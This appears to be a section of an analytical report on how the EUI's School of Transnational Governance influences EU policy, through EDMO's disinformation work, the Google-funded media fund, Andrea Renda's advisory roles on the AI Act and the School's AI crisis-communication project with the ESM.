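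Some of the EUI's other expertise on digital policy is currently outside the School, in the Centre for a Digital Society. Nobody listed on the Chair's team has a post there. The Centre's course for regulators deals more directly with the daily work of applying the AI Act than most of the Chair's publications do.

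## Links to EU institutions and the evidence of influence

A policy school can be said to have influence in the EU in any of four senses:

- it receives EU money
- it does work for an EU body under a contract
- its staff advise EU bodies
- EU lawmakers or officials adopt or cite its proposals or findings

The School's core grant and the EU recovery money behind the AI and Democracy Chair are funding, and most of its other links to EU institutions are contracts or advisory posts. Funding and contracts give the EU a hold over the School more than the reverse, because the payer decides what to pay for. Advisers get a hearing, but a seat on an expert group doesn't prove that anyone took the advice. Only adoption or citation is influence in the ordinary sense, and the few cases of it concern disinformation or work that a School professor did elsewhere.

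### The observatory on disinformation

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, is the School's most substantial work for the EU. In April 2020, a consortium led by the School won the Commission's tender for the project. Work started on 1 June 2020, according to the European Commission's *The European Digital Media Observatory project kicks off* (2020), and the first contract was for 30 months.

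At the launch, EDMO (2020) named three partners outside the EUI: a digital research centre at Aarhus University; the Athens Technology Center, which supplied the software; and the Italian fact-checkers Pagella Politica. Miguel Poiares Maduro, the School's founding director, was the first chair of EDMO's executive board. Madeleine De Cock Buning, another professor at the School, chaired the advisory board.

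In its first year the EDMO team mapped fact-checking in Europe, opened a secure online platform for fact-checkers and argued that researchers should have access to data from social media companies. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, now gives researchers such access. The Commission had already proposed this in its draft of December 2020, when EDMO was six months old, so the law is weak evidence of EDMO's influence.

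National and regional hubs do much of EDMO's local work. The first eight covered 14 countries, and by 2025 there were 15 hubs, with Ukraine and Moldova newly included. The EU funds them through separate grants, and EDMO's central team coordinates them. A local hub can catch misleading claims that a team in Florence would probably miss, such as a pro-Kremlin blogger's claim in 2026 that a Latvian pension supplement was worth only six cents.

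The EUI's consortium won a second 30-month mandate in December 2022, when the war in Ukraine had become a main subject, according to EDMO's *Second mandate for the European Digital Media Observatory on disinformation in Europe* (2022). The European Commission's *Commission launches call for the continuation of the European Digital Media Observatory* (2025) announced a third tender in July 2025, which offered up to €2.56 million and asked for more work on detecting and exposing disinformation campaigns. ATC, the Athens partner, says the EUI is again the coordinator and describes a move from building a network to early warning and joint investigations. The maximum price is almost the same as in 2020, so after inflation EDMO has less money for a more demanding job.

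EDMO's role in EU policy grew in November 2025, when the European Commission presented a plan to protect elections, media and public debate from manipulation. Under that plan, the *European Democracy Shield* (2025), EDMO is to build its own capacity for monitoring and analysis, particularly for elections and crises. The monitoring will cover every member state and the countries that hope to join. EDMO will also contribute to a new European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU bodies and national governments share information about manipulation campaigns. It will contribute through a platform for researchers, fact-checkers and civil society, which the Centre began to pilot on 29 September 2026, according to EDMO's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience launches the pilot phase* (2026).

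Geese (2025), a Green member of the European Parliament, stated in *Conflict of interest of the European Digital Media Observatory*, a written question to the Commission, that EDMO representatives had met the Commission's justice department to advise on the Democracy Shield. The plan went on to give EDMO a larger role. However, the Commission had issued the third tender four months before it published the plan, and it would have been odd to leave out the people who already did the monitoring.

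EDMO's relationship with the Commission is mainly contractual, though it also gives some advice. The Commission's praise is weak evidence of influence, since the Commission buys the service it is praising. Citations in the Parliament are better evidence. The European Parliament's *European Democracy Shield* (2025), a briefing on the Commission's plan, cites an EDMO finding that disinformation about the EU reached "the highest level since the monitoring began" in the month before the June 2024 European elections. That finding depends partly on what fact-checkers choose to check, and they probably looked harder at EU stories just before the elections. In September 2026 the Parliament also adopted a resolution that refers to EDMO's "crucial role" in monitoring, according to EDMO's newsletter. Both texts show that politicians and their staff use or value EDMO's work, but neither identifies a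 rule that EDMO changed.

### AI-generated disinformation in 2026

AI is now a regular subject of EDMO's bulletins. *Merchants of False Hopes and History Hackers*, the September newsletter (Cesarini, 2026), drew attention to AI-generated "doctors" that sell health products online, including one that promotes prostate supplements on YouTube. Paolo Cesarini, who now chairs EDMO's executive board, attributes such scams to the same business model that spreads political falsehoods, aimed at people with a different weakness.

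*The Factory of Discord* (Cesarini, 2026), the October newsletter, covered AI-powered disinformation about mobilisation in Ukraine. The French hub found that a photograph of an elderly couple being robbed was AI-generated, and the Iberian hub reported AI videos that spread a story of postal-vote fraud before a vote on 29 November.

These cases are relevant to the AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and requires those who publish deepfakes to label them. A collection of unlabelled fakes could help regulators see where these requirements are failing, but not how common such fakes are, because fact-checkers choose individual examples rather than a random sample. Marking also does little about people who deliberately break the rules, such as scammers who create fake doctors and are unlikely to label them.

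### Google's money and the media fund

The EUI co-founded the European Media and Information Fund (EMIF) in 2021, with a €25 million pledge from Google, to support work against disinformation. By 2025 the fund had paid for 121 projects in 29 countries, according to the EUI. It had also started a scheme, SAFE, to help fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups who face threats, harassment or lawsuits meant to silence them.

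The fund's money is private, so its link to the EU is through EDMO, which works for the Commission and advises the fund on what to ask applicants for and which projects to choose.

Google's motives were open to question from the start, because the company stood to gain from being seen to help, whatever else it intended. Rappler, a news site, reported the gift in 2021 "amid criticism tech giants are not doing enough" about disinformation, when regulators were hinting at tougher rules.

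The founders responded with a rule that keeps Google out of the fund's management. According to the European Media and Information Fund (2023), a three-member committee chaired by a representative of the Gulbenkian Foundation chooses who gets the money. Applicants compete for all grants, and Google has no claim to profit from the ideas or projects. The EUI's launch announcement, *European Fund established to build resilience against online disinformation*, includes a statement on the Commission's behalf that endorsed "strong safeguards" for the fund's independence and encouraged other private donors to join.

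These rules make it hard for Google to pick the winners or block a project it dislikes, but they leave open whether EDMO should advise the fund at all.

In October 2025 Geese made a formal complaint centred on the overlap with EDMO. According to her, EDMO receives €7,980,780 from the EU and has "a major role in decision-making" for a fund financed by Google. EDMO had also hosted the fund's 2025 summer conference. Geese's question is an allegation, not a finding, and "advisory role" may be a fairer description, since the management committee has the final say. But she has identified a real problem, because EDMO is supposed to expose disinformation on Google's services while also helping to distribute Google's money to people who study disinformation.

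EDMO's recent output does not suggest that it is protecting Google. Cesarini's example of a fake doctor was on YouTube, which Google owns, and in October 2026 he called for more transparency and accountability from technology companies. But this evidence is weaker because Google's five-year commitment dated from March 2021 and should have ended by the time both newsletters appeared. Newsletters from 2021 to 2025 would be a better test.

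### Andrea Renda and the AI Act

Andrea Renda appears to have contributed more directly to EU law on AI than most of his colleagues at the School, but he did the main work elsewhere. He is a part-time professor of digital policy in Florence and has several other posts that are easy to confuse.

| Institution | Renda's work |
|---|---|
| The School | Courses on AI policy and emerging technologies; executive training; research projects on blockchain and the future of work |
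| CEPS, a Brussels think tank | Director of research since November 2023; head of the unit on regulation and the digital economy |
| College of Europe, Bruges | "Google Chair" in digital innovation, September 2017 to August 2020 |
| European Commission | Member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI; adviser on research and industrial policy |
| European Parliament | Member of the international advisory board of its science and technology panel |

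Renda held the Google Chair at the College of Europe during the expert group's work, so he was advising the Commission on AI while in a post named after a company that any AI rules would affect. PubAffairs Bruxelles gives the chair's dates, and the College confirms that it no longer existed by September 2020. It is fair to question the College and the Commission about this overlap, but not the School, which had no connection to the chair. The chair was also unrelated to Google's later gift to the media fund.

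The expert group is the clearest case of advice that reached EU law. The Commission appointed its 52 members in 2018, and the following year they published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination. The AI Act cites the guidelines in its preamble and makes some of the requirements, such as human oversight, binding for high-risk systems. Renda's contribution cannot be measured from outside because the group published the guidelines jointly.

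His other contribution is easier to identify. Renda was the first author of a study supporting the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act. The Commission publishes an impact assessment before it proposes a major law, comparing the options and estimating their costs. It contracted CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to do the study, and decided what it should cover. The researchers still had a chance to affect the law early, when the Commission was choosing which systems to regulate and estimating how much compliance might cost.

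The contract for the study was with CEPS and its partners, so the School can't take credit for it, but the School gains a teacher who knows how the AI Act came about, which is valuable to students. CEPS's profile of Renda lists the School's courses and projects separately from his advisory posts.

There is less to report about the School's own part in the AI Act. The AI and Democracy Chair held a closed meeting on the subject in May 2023, during the negotiations, but this does not in itself amount to a contribution to the law. The next opportunity to contribute was the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from hundreds of organisations and individuals. The EUI lists the Chair's main activities in its review of that academic year but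 mentions no work on the code. A formal role would probably have appeared there, since annual reviews are meant to publicise achievements. Individual members of staff may still have sent in comments.

### Former officials, auditors and a lending fund

Several people who once held senior posts at the Commission have taught at the School, including José Manuel Barroso and Claus Haugaard Sørensen on the introductory AI course. Jos Delbeke, who once ran the Commission's climate department, holds the climate chair. These personal links come closest to advisory ones, but they mostly benefit the School, which gains contacts and inside knowledge. The presence of former officials on the staff is not evidence that they still shape decisions in Brussels.

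The School also trains people who work for the EU. In 2020 it gave the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, five webinars on what the pandemic meant for regulation, the economy and the digital world. It has contributed to courses in which the Commission's Joint Research Centre teaches policymakers in the Western Balkans to use evidence. This work for EU bodies belongs with the contracts. Auditors may have gained new ideas about digital policy, but no public evidence connects the webinars to an audit or a recommendation.

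Emilia Gómez, a scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sits on the advisory board of the School's AI and Democracy Chair. She could carry the Chair's ideas back to her colleagues, but because her role is to advise the Chair, her seat is better evidence of the Commission's influence on the Chair than of the reverse.

The School's most recent AI project with a public body is with the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which lends to euro-area governments in financial trouble. Euro-area states created the ESM by a treaty among themselves, and it is not an EU institution. The project resembles the School's contract work but provides little evidence about the School's influence on the EU.

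The partnership between the European University Institute (EUI) and the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) began with crisis communication in general. Governments and lenders have to explain themselves quickly in a crisis, and a careless statement can make a bank run or a market panic worse. The partners held a workshop in April 2024 and a training course that December, and published a handbook for public institutions in April 2025, according to Bojovic (2025), in *EUI–ESM Conference on Crisis Communication*. Georgios Papaconstantinou, the former Greek finance minister, opened their conference in November 2025 with lessons from the Greek debt crisis.

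At that conference, Dimitrios Kanelis presented MILA, a tool that classifies the tone of monetary policy statements and is meant to make its reasoning easy to inspect. A central bank could use it to check whether a statement sounds more alarming than the bank intended. In another talk, Dmitry Erokhin described using AI to analyse more than 76,000 YouTube comments about the power cut in Spain and Portugal, which revealed strong negativity, distrust and widespread misinformation. He argued that institutions could watch for rumours in real time and answer them before they spread. That is plausible, but an analysis of past comments doesn't show that early answers would have worked, and YouTube commenters are not typical of the public.

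AI became the main subject when the School and the ESM brought together policymakers, communication staff and researchers on 5–6 November 2026. According to the EUI, they discussed AI as both a tool and a threat in a crisis, and tested the draft principles of a new handbook. If public institutions adopt those principles, the School will have a modest but traceable effect on how officials use AI.

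### EU money and criticism of EU policy

MCC Brussels' *A shield against democracy* makes the bluntest attack on EDMO's independence. It argues that EDMO and similar bodies are "structurally dependent on EU financing" and help Brussels control which stories people believe. MCC Brussels is a partisan think tank, an offshoot of a Hungarian college that Viktor Orbán's government endowed. It is right about the funding, but dependence on EU money only gives EDMO a motive to please the Commission. The charge that EDMO helps Brussels control what people believe needs evidence that it has changed or withheld findings to suit the Commission.

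TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026), a brief from a network of European research institutes, separates constructive criticism of how the EU carries out the Democracy Shield from "illiberal" attacks on the whole idea. The distinction is useful as long as defenders of the plan don't use it to dismiss awkward questions. Geese's complaint, for example, came from a Green politician, not an opponent of the EU.

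Some reasons for concern don't depend on MCC's politics. The Commission writes the terms of each EDMO tender and chooses the winner, and the EUI's consortium has had to return for a new contract twice. EDMO's public response to the Democracy Shield reads like a partner's. In *European Democracy Shield*, EDMO acknowledged the Commission's "renewed commitment to enforce its digital rulebook" and declared itself ready to play its part. The Commission has described EDMO and its hubs as independent of any public authority, which is reassuring about their legal position, but the Commission is also their funder.

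However, people at the School with EU funding do sometimes depart from the official line. The AI and Democracy Chair's handbook doesn't simply recommend the AI Act to Latin America. Daniel Innerarity's call for independent checks before AI systems cause harm goes further than the Act, which lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. When government officials suggested in October 2026 that a single mastermind was behind unrest in several European countries, EDMO's Cesarini urged caution about who was responsible.

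None of these examples is a direct attack on the Commission, so they show that disagreement is possible more than that it is common. Open censorship is also an unlikely explanation, because the School could survive without the EDMO contract. The first contract was worth about €1 million a year, shared among several partners, compared with a core grant of €9.65 million.

EU money is more likely to affect which subjects the school studies. The Commission has paid for six years of work on disinformation, most of which concerns what foreign governments, scammers and technology companies do wrong. It has less reason to pay for a study of its own mistakes in enforcing the AI Act, and a school that depends on outside grants may never write one.
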